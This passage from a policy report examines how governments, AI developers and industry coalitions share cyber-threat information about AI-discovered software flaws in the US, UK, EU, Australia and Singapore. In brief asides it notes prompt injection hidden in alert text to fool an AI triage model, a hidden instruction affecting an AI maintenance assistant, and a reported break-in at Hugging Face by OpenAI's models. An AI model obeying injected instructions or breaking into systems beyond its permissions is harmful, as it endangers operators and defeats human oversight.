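Trump presented the task force as a way to coordinate the whole government's dealings with AI companies and operators. The White House can bring together agencies such as the Defense Department and the FTC, which CISA has no authority to direct. Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that Vice President Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. The White House may get more out of that approach than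 a single agency would, because chief executives are more likely to respond to the president's staff. The December deadlines were agreed about two months after the task force began, which is some evidence of that responsiveness.

The administration has separately defended its cuts to CISA. According to Karpf, it accused the agency in a budget document of being "more focused on censorship than on protecting the nation’s critical systems". That complaint concerns CISA's past work on online misinformation and does not explain why the government would need fewer people to help power companies with attacks.

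CISA still has some role in AI security. Trump's June order made CISA, the Treasury and the NSA responsible for a classified process for testing AI models. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said at the time that the agency was ready to play a leading part. Axios reported that he had joined early White House calls with companies about Mythos, although two sources described the agency's role as secondary.

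*President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a statement the White House published on November 26, describes a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort" to protect critical infrastructure. Such a statement can direct attention and set priorities, but it cannot protect a company from a lawsuit or require anyone to report attacks.

The White House is well placed to get promises from six large developers, but it is a poor substitute for an agency that can take a call from a county dispatcher at any hour, compare the attack with recent ones and warn other counties. The task force could use its remaining weeks to decide who will do that work after February 12, and whether CISA will get the staff for it.

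## Channels run by companies and sectors

AI developers and software companies were already coordinating fixes for flaws found by AI when the US government launched Gold Eagle, so critics such as Alex Stamos saw no need for it. By their own counts, Anthropic and OpenAI have found tens of thousands of flaws and helped get several hundred fixed in open-source software, more than any public record shows for Gold Eagle. But Anthropic started with software makers and very large organizations, and small utilities still have the most trouble using what both companies offer.

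### Who gets Anthropic's strongest models

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026 with 11 partners: nine technology companies, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received Claude Mythos Preview. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and a public report within 90 days. Partners were to share what lessons they could with one another. Anthropic also suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to run this work.

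On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that the first group had not represented power, water and health care well. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a town's water utility would never affect that many, but an attack on the maker of its pump controllers might. Choosing the manufacturer makes sense because the utility usually has no source code to scan, and one fix by the manufacturer can protect thousands of plants.

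Since October 6, security teams have been able to apply for three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Level | Who it is for | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, most operators, open-source maintainers | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Teams that test systems by attacking them | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Teams authorized to attack critical systems, such as power grids, as a test | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

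Glasswing members move to the third level. A small utility can now apply for the first level without an invitation, but it must have a paid plan, use multi-factor login and replace its access keys every week. To watch for misuse, Anthropic keeps data on most participants' use of the models, and it may withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

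### How many flaws got fixed

By May 22, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. A company that owns its code can fix it without asking anyone. Open-source projects were much slower, as the figures in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) show:

| Stage | Flaws in open-source software |
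|---|---|
| The model rated them serious | 6,202 |
| Outside experts or Anthropic staff had checked them | 1,752 |
| They were real | 1,587 |
| They were real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them as serious | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. The company gave three reasons for the low number of fixes: maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before a flaw is made public, some fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded.

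The backlog remained in late summer, nearly five months after the launch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, which is still less than 2 percent of the findings. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, which may explain some of the difference between the two counts.

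Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4 percent of checked findings are real, because the ledger lists more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic can withdraw a false report in a day, while a real flaw can take months to fix. Withdrawn findings make up 9 percent of the ledger, about the share expected if Anthropic's claim is right, but the final share could be higher because most cases are still open.

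His figures on severity are more worrying for operators. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. A plant that can install only two patches during a planned shutdown gets little help choosing them from a model that rates nearly every flaw as serious.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic expects people to trust its figures without seeing the details, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he found something "fishy" in the data. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. For many of them, it has published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint of the details. Once the details are public, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, but this does not prove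 that its totals are right.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI announced Daybreak in May 2026. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as more open than Anthropic's program but still restricted. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red adds specialized models for finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, monitors what they do and limits them to approved uses.

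By September 3, about 2,000 organizations and workspaces had approval. That day OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and power operators, local governments, community banks and others with few security resources. A week later, OpenAI approved every verified U.S. government body for Daybreak Blue at half price. This was its first such offer to state, local and tribal governments.

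Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. The credits could still be very valuable to a utility that would otherwise have nothing. But they also help OpenAI win customers, who may have to pay once the credits run out. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying does not guarantee access.

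OpenAI has already helped some utilities directly. After attacks on US water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with technical help. It also holds meetings with utilities, and the participants in the second meeting came from 40 states and the District of Columbia and together serve more than half the US population. Large companies probably serve most of those people, because the country has about 50,000 community water systems and most of them are small.

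OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet for open-source software. Experts check each finding and prepare a patch before a maintainer sees the finding. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 858 issues in 41 projects, with 263 patches written and 143 accepted. The accepted patches are good evidence because maintainers chose to use them. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) also counted over 500,000 fixed findings in code that users had scanned, but this figure is harder to interpret because the company's software judged automatically whether the findings were fixed. Human reviewers had marked about 70,000 findings as fixed.

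### Three routes for one report

In the earlier Gold Eagle example, a bank used an AI model to find a flaw in an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. The bank could also report the flaw to one of three private programs, all of which started between May and July 2026.

**Akrites** belongs to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. Its 19 founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Citi and JPMorganChase, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). A shared response team receives the bank's report, removes duplicates, confirms the flaw and prepares a patch, normally before it contacts the volunteers who maintain the library. The volunteers decide how to use the patch, and everyone publishes at the same time. Akrites promises to maintain the library itself if nobody else does any more.

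**Athena** is a coalition led by Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software. The bank would have to join and submit its report through an encrypted portal. Chainguard then traces when the flaw first appeared and builds a repaired version. Chainguard's *Athena* says members can use this version for 30 days before the flaw becomes public. Security companies in the coalition also get advance details so they can block attacks on their customers' networks. *Expanding Athena*, also from Chainguard, says each company must first describe which attacks it can block and how much notice it needs, and that a person reviews every description. Chainguard hands the finished fix to Akrites, which deals with the volunteers.

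**Lightwell** is a commercial service from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, an open-source software company. A bank that finds a flaw in open-source software can report it confidentially and ask for a fix to the exact version it runs. According to Techzine, engineers and AI models write and test the fix, and the bank receives a ready-to-use patch. Red Hat also offers the fix to the volunteers who maintain the software. Only financial companies can submit reports for now. Red Hat says other sectors will follow, including government, health care and telecommunications, but it does not name power or water.

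| Program | Who gets the fix first | What a water utility could get |
|---|---|---|
| Akrites | The library's maintainers | The public fix, once its equipment maker adopts it |
| Athena | Coalition members | Blocked attacks, if one of its security suppliers takes part |
| Lightwell | The company that reported the flaw | Repaired older software, if the utility or its supplier subscribes |

Lightwell's approach of repairing old versions would suit a plant well, because plants are slow to upgrade. Athena's blocking is less useful there, because a filter run by an internet company can protect a utility's billing website but not a pump controller that an intruder reaches through a forgotten modem.

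Early access creates a fairness problem. At Athena's launch in June, Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* (2026) reported fixes for 500 projects. Chainguard expected to start passing fixes to the volunteer maintainers in July, but its disclosures began on September 28. Members may have had some fixes about three months before the maintainers did. Publishing the flaws before patches were ready would have been worse, but operators outside the coalition had no say in the decision to wait.

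Having so many programs can also lead to conflicting work. If the bank reports a flaw to Lightwell and a hospital reports the same flaw to Gold Eagle, two teams may write different patches. On a security mailing list in August, one participant worried that Akrites would create a parallel process. Perron (2026), who directs Akrites' response team, replied that Akrites would use the channels projects already have. Chainguard, IBM and Red Hat are founding members of Akrites, so their reports could at least reach the volunteers by a single path. Akrites has also promised to coordinate with government efforts.

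### What AI developers tell one another

These programs handle flaws in software. AI developers also have reason to warn one another about attackers, who can switch to another company's model after a ban. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to share such information. The agreement covers weaknesses in their models (such as ways around the safeguards), attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and new abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

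One example became public in April 2026, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to compare signs of distillation, the copying of a model by training on its answers. Doubts about antitrust law limited what they shared, which is understandable because the 2015 Act may not cover distillation.

That exchange protects the developers' own products. Operators would gain more from a warning that a banned hacker had been asking about pump controllers. The forum keeps its exchanges confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever circulated such a warning or one has reached a utility.

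### The center for state and local governments

Sector ISACs reach many more operators than the AI developers' forum. Most treat AI as another topic for their usual warnings and advice. For example, FS-ISAC published papers in 2024 on AI threats to banks and on how banks can use AI safely.

The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) serves state and local governments, public utilities, hospitals and schools. It is part of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, and the federal government had long funded much of its work. CISA cut part of that funding in March 2025 and ended its agreement with the nonprofit on September 30, the day the 2015 Act first lapsed. The MS-ISAC then began charging for membership, so small public utilities now have to pay for services that federal funding used to cover.

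On September 3, 2026, the nonprofit Center for Internet Security and OpenAI announced a pilot project in which governments and infrastructure operators of different sizes will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses, check them and decide which to fix first (Center for Internet Security, 2026). OpenAI is providing training, hands-on help and access to Daybreak. The Center has promised guidance and recommendations for others.

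This could suit small utilities better than model access alone, because someone will show their staff what to do with the results. But one partner sells the product they will be judging, and the other recently lost federal money. Their recommendations would be more convincing if they also tested a rival model and a cheaper option, such as a technician who visits each site for two days.

ISACs could also use AI to sort the alerts their members' networks produce. Suppose a center receives 10,000 alerts a day, 20 of which come from real attacks, and its analysts can read 500. If they chose alerts at random, they would catch about one attack. A model that passed on 95 percent of the real attacks and 1 percent of the false alarms would leave them about 119 alerts to read, including 19 of the 20 attacks.

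The center would be much better off, but it would still miss about one attack a day, and its analysts might stop checking the alerts the model had rejected. An attacker could also put a prompt injection in the text of an alert. The analysts in this example would have time to read about 380 more alerts a day, so they could check a random sample of the rejected ones.

### Large operators organize themselves

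Some of the largest operators have formed their own group. In *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, Geller (2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026, as some operators were losing faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help them. CIPAC had been closed for almost a year by then, and its replacement was still months away.

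The alliance's main goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis. Companies from different sectors have good reason to plan together. If an attack cut power and phone service in one region, the power company would need phones to direct its repair crews, and the phone company would need power for its towers. The two could agree beforehand on what to restore first. An alliance of very large companies may still overlook a town whose only power supplier is a small cooperative.

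The same companies appear in several of these programs. JPMorganChase was a launch partner in Glasswing and a founder of both Akrites and the alliance, and it is a member of Athena. The bank can use what it learns in one program to improve another, but an organization with the resources to join four programs needs outside help less than almost any other. Its security chief, Pat Opet, wants Akrites to measure success in "patch deployment, not patch publication", which is the right measure for operators.

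On August 27, more than 100 technology and security companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter warning that AI-enabled attacks would soon become far more widespread (Coker 2026, *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*). A week later, OpenAI said more than 150 organizations supported the letter.

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* contains the full text of a letter whose signatories want every organization to treat cyber defense as an immediate priority. Where an operator cannot install a patch without disrupting an essential service, the signatories advise adding other protections and checking that they work. They ask AI developers to provide funding, training and access to models, but set no amounts or deadlines. Many of the signatories sell the tools they recommend.

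The letter is nevertheless evidence that companies cannot manage alone. Its signatories ask governments to strengthen existing channels for sharing threat intelligence, coordinate responses to attacks, and pay for defenses at essential services that lack staff or money.

### What the smallest utilities still need

A water utility that serves 8,000 people might have one employee who looks after its computers. That employee can apply to Anthropic or OpenAI and may get an answer within days. Anthropic's original price for Mythos Preview was $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. At that price, a review of the utility's settings and remote connections would cost $625 if the model read 20 million tokens and wrote one million. The utility could probably afford that, even without credits.

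The harder part comes after the model has listed the weaknesses. If it lists 40, the employee has to work out which are real, ask the controller's maker about some of them and fix the rest without stopping the pumps. Several private programs can help the manufacturer write a better patch, but few would send anyone to help the utility install it. A government could pay for that help, perhaps through the MS-ISAC, whether or not the utility ever became a paying customer.

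Governments can also provide intelligence that companies lack. If an agency told the sector's ISAC that a foreign group had already used one of the 40 weaknesses against a power company abroad, the utility's employee would know which one to fix that afternoon.

Antitrust law is another reason to involve a public body. A coalition that gives some banks fixes a month before their competitors could draw antitrust complaints, particularly if it refused to admit a competitor. It could reduce that risk by publishing its membership rules and letting a neutral organization decide who joins. Anthropic itself has suggested an independent body with public and private members, which would help and could also reserve seats for small operators that no company has a commercial reason to invite.

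The private programs are well suited to the technical work because they already have the models and many of the engineers. A federal office that scanned the same software libraries would often waste effort. Public money would do more good if it paid for the hands-on help and warnings that these companies have little reason to provide to a town of 8,000 people.

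## Forums in Britain, Australia, the European Union, Japan and Singapore

Britain and Australia rely mainly on forums that companies join voluntarily, although both also require operators to report serious incidents. The European Union, Japan and Singapore have written more of their information sharing into law. British financial authorities were especially active on powerful AI models in 2026, and held several rounds of talks with banks about Claude Mythos Preview, which few of those banks could use.

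### Britain's resilience group for finance

The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) plans for events that could stop payments, trading or access to bank accounts. The Bank of England set it up in 2015 as a partnership between financial authorities and industry, according to the Bank's *SIMEX 24* (2024). Its board consists of senior executives from the most important banks, insurers and market infrastructures (companies that run payment, clearing and settlement systems), according to UK Finance's *Financial sector publishes its collective view systemic risks*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also takes part.

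The group had worked on AI before Mythos. In May 2025, its AI Taskforce published guidance on managing the risks of generative AI and labeled it TLP:CLEAR so that any bank could use it, according to FS-ISAC's *CMORG AI Taskforce Publishes AI Guidance* (2025).

Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, Mythos was on the agenda of both the group and its taskforce, as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported. The Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, were due to attend. On April 22 the Bank of England and other representatives of the sector said the sector was prepared for Mythos and similar models (Insurance Journal, 2026).

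The authorities sounded less confident in the following months. In May the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury warned that firms which had neglected basic security would become steadily more exposed. In June CMORG told banks that they might have to fix flaws in days, or even hours, instead of weeks, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). In a later survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88 percent of responding firms expected the hacking abilities of the strongest models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

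The April statement may have been true of what it covered, because a bank can have good emergency plans and still fix flaws too slowly. But a claim that a whole sector is prepared should be backed by tests, and the tests involving AI, listed in Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), came later. In October CMORG simulated the failure of a global cloud provider. An exercise planned for December was to examine how the authorities would coordinate if several AI-related incidents happened at once. In 2027 the Bank will include an AI scenario in its stress test of how firms keep services running and restore them.

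### A forum for banks that use strong AI models

In July 2026 the Bank of England started a second forum with a narrower purpose, in which members compare how they use the most capable AI models for cyber defense. The Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* lists systemically important banks and market infrastructures in UK-headquartered groups as participants, along with the FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC, but no AI developers.

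Much of what the forum has made public concerns methods. One article, the Bank of England's *Frontier AI*, covers harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and controls what it can do. A bank that wants a model to look for flaws in its payment software might use a harness that gives the model a copy of the code, blocks its access to the internet, makes it reproduce each flaw it reports, and sends only the confirmed ones to an engineer. A bank that has spent two months getting this right can save another bank most of that time. The advice also stays useful much longer than a malicious internet address does, and a bank can share it without revealing its own weaknesses.

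When the forum started, the few banks in Britain with access to Mythos were mainly the local operations of American lenders. If the forum's membership rule admitted only UK-headquartered groups, it left out the banks with the most experience of the model that was causing concern.

Members also have to speak in front of the authorities that supervise them. If a bank says that its model found 400 flaws in old payment systems and that half of them will have to wait until spring, its regulator hears this too. The Bank of England has said that the forum's articles create no new regulatory expectations, which reassures banks about the published advice, but a supervisor can still ask about the 200 unpatched flaws the following week. It is therefore safer for members to discuss harness design than unpatched flaws.

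Outsiders can read some of what the forum has learned. They cannot tell whether any bank has fixed a flaw sooner because of it.

The Bank created a third body, the Systemic Resilience Council, to coordinate responses to risks that affect the whole financial system. At the council's first meeting, on December 2, the Bank pressed lenders to move faster to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, according to Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026). The Bank set no new deadline. A large bank can send people to all three bodies, but a small lender will mostly have to rely on what the bodies publish.

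### Waiting for Mythos

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that an Anthropic executive said on April 16 that British financial institutions would get Mythos within the next week. Three months later, Harriet Rees, the chief information officer of Starling Bank and a government-appointed AI adviser, said very few banks in Britain had access. The head of one of the country's largest banks still had no date for it, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*.

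The US government caused part of the delay by restricting who could use the model. At the end of June it allowed Anthropic to release the model to trusted American organizations, and in July Anthropic said it had begun giving the newer Mythos 5 to organizations abroad. Meanwhile OpenAI gave several more British banks access to its GPT-5.5 cybersecurity model, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI moves into UK banks as Anthropic restricts access to Mythos*, so banks without Mythos could still use AI to look for flaws.

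The wait probably harmed the banks less than their frustration suggests, because banks mainly need to find flaws, and Epoch AI judged it unclear whether the model had an advantage at that. But British regulators learned that they could arrange meetings about a model and still be unable to get it for the companies they supervise.

Rees wants Britain to build its own models and to work with AI companies in other countries, including France and China. Rohit Dhawan, the head of AI at Lloyds Banking Group, suggested that the government could designate AI companies as critical providers to the financial sector, as it had just done with four American cloud companies. Dhawan's idea would do more for information sharing than Rees's, because a designated provider has to tell regulators and the firms that use it about serious incidents. Banks would then hear of a break-in at an AI developer even though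 no developer belongs to their forum.

Regulators in the European Union also discussed Mythos with the heads of banks, according to S&P Global. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic will give UK banks access to its Mythos cybersecurity model* (2026) reported that the European Central Bank was preparing its own talks in April. In July, the central bank sent the letter asking large lenders for plans on AI-driven cyber risk. As a supervisor of lenders, it can demand written plans, a power that voluntary forums lack.

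Andrew Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international watchdog. By late summer, he had written to finance ministers of the G20 group of large economies that cyber risk from the strongest AI models was the "most immediate concern" for the financial system. He asked institutions to prepare for disruption at several firms at once, or at a supplier they share (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*).

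### What the NCSC offers other operators

A British water or power company cannot join the banks' forums, but it can work directly with the NCSC. Under a scheme called Industry 100, companies lend the agency staff part-time and keep paying their salaries. An engineer from a water company might spend one day a week with the agency's analysts, explain which warnings would make sense in a pumping station, and return with a better idea of what attackers are doing. The scheme suits large companies better than small ones, since a utility with one computer specialist can hardly spare that person. The NCSC has also offered an online platform, dating from 2013, where organizations exchange threat information in confidence.

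Britain has no equivalent of the liability protection in the US 2015 Act. It offers organizations that share information other protections, though these do not stop customers from suing. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which is exempt from freedom-of-information law, so a reporter cannot use that law to obtain the NCSC's notes of a conversation with a utility. The NCSC has also agreed with the data protection regulator that it will not pass on what an organization tells it in confidence unless that organization consents. The regulator may reduce a company's fine if the company sought the NCSC's help.

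Operators of essential services also have to report serious incidents to their regulators within 72 hours. A government bill introduced in November 2025 proposed a first notice within 24 hours. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in October that ministers were planning further changes to legislation and incident response because of AI.

### The Five Eyes statement

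The NCSC was also one of six agencies that issued the broadest public warning of the year. On June 22, 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) told business leaders that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Two American agencies signed, CISA and the National Security Agency.

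The agencies recommended exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing patches faster, replacing unsupported equipment, tightening control over who can log in, and rehearsing the response to break-ins. They acknowledged that none of these steps was new.

A bank can follow the advice on patching more easily than a plant can, although the agencies warned that delay is especially dangerous for operational systems with long update cycles. The first step, taking equipment such as a pump controller off the internet, suits a plant better because it needs no patch and removes attackers' easiest way in.

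The statement contained no threat indicators, deadlines or new channel for reports. The agencies called their sharing of threat information with one another critical to collective security, but did not say how more of it would reach operators. The statement will probably be used inside companies, where a security manager who has been asking for money can show the board a page signed by six agency heads.

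### Australia's network for all hazards

Australia's main forum is the Trusted Information Sharing Network, which connects operators with all levels of government through eleven sector groups (*Trusted Information Sharing Network*, government directory entry). Members identify risks, close security gaps in their sectors and advise on policy, according to *Trusted Information Sharing Network* by the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), part of the Department of Home Affairs. The government supplies each group with a secretariat and expert advice (CISC, *Trusted Information Sharing Network (TISN) for data storage and processing*). One group is for data storage and processing companies, so it is the obvious one for a data center that runs AI models.

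The network covers all hazards, including floods and equipment failures, so an operator could use it to warn others about a dosing model that drifts without being attacked. It is not publicly known whether any operator has done so.

Since 2024 Australian law has limited what the government may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident. Agencies can use it to help the company and protect others, but regulators generally cannot use it to punish the company. Operators are less sure about sharing information covered by the country's main infrastructure security law, which restricts its disclosure. A 2026 review of that law recommended clearer rules on what operators may share and suggested that regulators treat information sharing as a reason for leniency, according to CI-ISAC Australia's *Bi-directional intelligence sharing SOCI Act review*.

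That second proposal would give companies a financial reason to take part. Suppose taking part costs an operator $50,000 a year, and the operator has a 5 percent chance each year of facing a $2 million penalty. If taking part cut the penalty by 30 percent, the expected saving would be $30,000 a year, even if the operator received no useful warnings. However, a regulator can see who has joined more easily than who has contributed, so a company could attend every meeting, say nothing and still ask for the lower penalty.

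CI-ISAC Australia has a stake in the proposal because it is the kind of body that companies would join. It is a member-run center for all sectors and says it has more than 100 member organizations. It also runs a health care sharing network that the government commissioned as a trial.

The government has so far relied more on rules than on the network to address AI. Requirements it issued in June 2026 are partly meant to prepare operators for the risks of emerging technologies such as AI, according to techpartner.news' *Australian government issues new critical infrastructure rules*.

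### How soon the government has to know

Even where the forums are voluntary, the law sets a deadline for serious incidents. Suppose a company discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an intruder has seriously disrupted an essential service. Its first report would be due at these times:

| Where | First report due | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Monday, 11 a.m. | Two hours after the operator learns of the incident |
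| Australia | Monday, 9 p.m. | 12 hours if the disruption is significant, otherwise 72 |
| EU, banks | Tuesday, 9 a.m. at the latest | Four hours after the bank classifies the incident as major, and normally no more than 24 after it learns of it |
| EU, most other operators | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | 24 hours |
| Britain, essential services other than finance | Thursday, 9 a.m. | 72 hours |

The planned American rule would match Britain's. A two-hour deadline lets an agency warn others while the attack is still going on, which matters more when the intruder is an AI agent. But after two hours an operator knows little more than that something is wrong and perhaps which system is affected, and the few people who have to write the report are also trying to restore service.

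### The EU's two reporting laws

The NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, is the EU's general cybersecurity law for essential services, including energy, water, health care and transport. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024, but most missed the deadline. An operator with plants in several countries may therefore have faced the new rules in some and the old ones in others.

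NIS2 requires operators to report incidents in stages. The early warning is due within 24 hours of discovery and mainly has to indicate whether the operator suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. A fuller notification, due within 72 hours of discovery, adds a first assessment of the damage and any threat indicators the operator has. A final report is due a month after that notification. This staging is sensible because operators can report early without having to guess at a cause on the first day.

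The directive also requires the national response team or authority that receives the early warning to reply, where possible within 24 hours, with initial feedback and, if the operator asks, advice on what to do. The DHS playbook on AI incidents set no such deadline. A power company that has disconnected its AI maintenance assistant could learn from the reply whether anyone else has seen the same hidden instruction.

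Besides mandatory reporting, NIS2 requires member states to let operators exchange threat information voluntarily, including near misses they do not have to report. Reporting an incident does not by itself increase an operator's liability. This protection is weaker than the American one because customers can still sue over the incident and the directive does not prevent the report from being used as evidence in court.

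Privacy law complicates sharing because European courts have held that an internet address can count as personal data. A company therefore needs a lawful reason to share the address an attack came from. Security is usually reason enough, but a cautious lawyer may still want to check.

NIS2 generally leaves out organizations with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover. A village water company may therefore have no duty to report and no right to a reply within a day, although it can report voluntarily.

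Banks, insurers and other financial firms follow a separate regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied directly in every member state since January 2025, without national laws. A firm must send its first report within four hours of deciding that an incident is major. DORA also lets financial firms share threat information within trusted groups. The groups must protect business secrets and personal data and obey competition law, and each firm must tell its supervisor when it joins one. Supervisors can therefore find out how many firms take part, which British and American officials often cannot.

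Neither law treats AI as a separate subject. An attack by an AI agent is reportable only if it does enough damage, so a failed attack does not have to be reported.

### The AI Act's incident reports

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering the failures that cybersecurity law misses. It requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, including malfunctions that involve no attacker. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

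Suppose a model that controls chlorine dosing counts as such a component, and it drifts so far that people fall seriously ill. The water company would have to tell the supplier at once. The supplier would have to report to the authorities within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten if someone had died. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

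This is the only compulsory scheme described here that clearly covers a drifting model, but its reporting threshold is high. If an engineer noticed the bad doses in time, nobody would have to report them, and other plants using the same model would get no warning from the authorities.

An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until those duties apply, the Act does not require the dosing model's supplier to report the model's failure.

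Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach connected with their model.

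That second limit might well have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and it is far shorter than the weeks or months that AI companies took to disclose some of their incidents in 2026. A large drawback for operators is that the report goes to the AI Office, and the reporting duty does not require the office to warn a power company or a hospital. The EU has a duty on developers that the United States lacks, but it still needs someone to relay warnings from these reports to the response teams that operators deal with under NIS2.

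### Singapore gives operators secret intelligence

Singapore also has compulsory reporting. More unusually, its government announced in October 2025 that it would share classified threat intelligence with organizations in critical sectors, including energy, telecommunications and finance. This was a first for the country, according to The Star's *Singapore gov't to share classified threat intelligence with critical sectors* (2025). The government had recently uncovered attacks on critical infrastructure by UNC3886, an espionage group that security researchers link to China. Some operators could also get help searching their networks for intruders and testing their defenses.

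Agencies can give operators classified intelligence that they cannot put in a public advisory. For example, an agency might learn from an intercepted message that a group plans to break into power companies' networks through one model of router. If the agency published the router's name, the group would realize that somebody was reading its messages. A private briefing lets the companies check their routers without revealing the agency's source.

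People who are given secret information often can't act on it themselves. A power company's security chief may be allowed to know a secret about a router when the contractor who maintains it is not, so the chief would have to order a check without giving the real reason. When a member of parliament asked how Singapore's government would safeguard such information, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) described the sharing as part of a wider effort to equip operators against advanced threats.

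Singapore's plan to give operators the government's own threat-detection tools may avoid part of this problem. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA advisory on risks associated with frontier AI models* (2026) mentions the plan in describing the country's tightening rules. A tool could in principle search a company's network for secret indicators without showing them to the staff. But the company would have to trust a government program inside its systems, which some companies would refuse if they had a choice.

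Singapore's government reacted quickly to the strongest AI models. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) issued a non-binding advisory in April 2026. Siew (2026) reported in *Singapore tells banks, key infrastructure operators to beef up defence* that by May 5 the chief executives of the major financial institutions had met their regulator to discuss a collective response. On May 5 a minister told parliament that the CSA had written to the boards and senior executives of critical operators about urgent security reviews. "This is not an issue that should be delegated to IT teams alone," he said, according to The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026).

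It is less clear whether the reviews were compulsory. The Online Citizen reported an order, while the agency describes an open letter with recommendations. The difference may be small in practice, because the agency also writes the security code that these operators must follow, and a board that ignored its letter would be taking a risk.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore also requires operators to earn a government cybersecurity certificate by the end of 2027, according to its *CSA’s Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape*. The existing law covers the systems that run an essential service, and the certificate extends good practice to the networks around them. This is sensible because most AI-assisted attacks have so far hit office systems.

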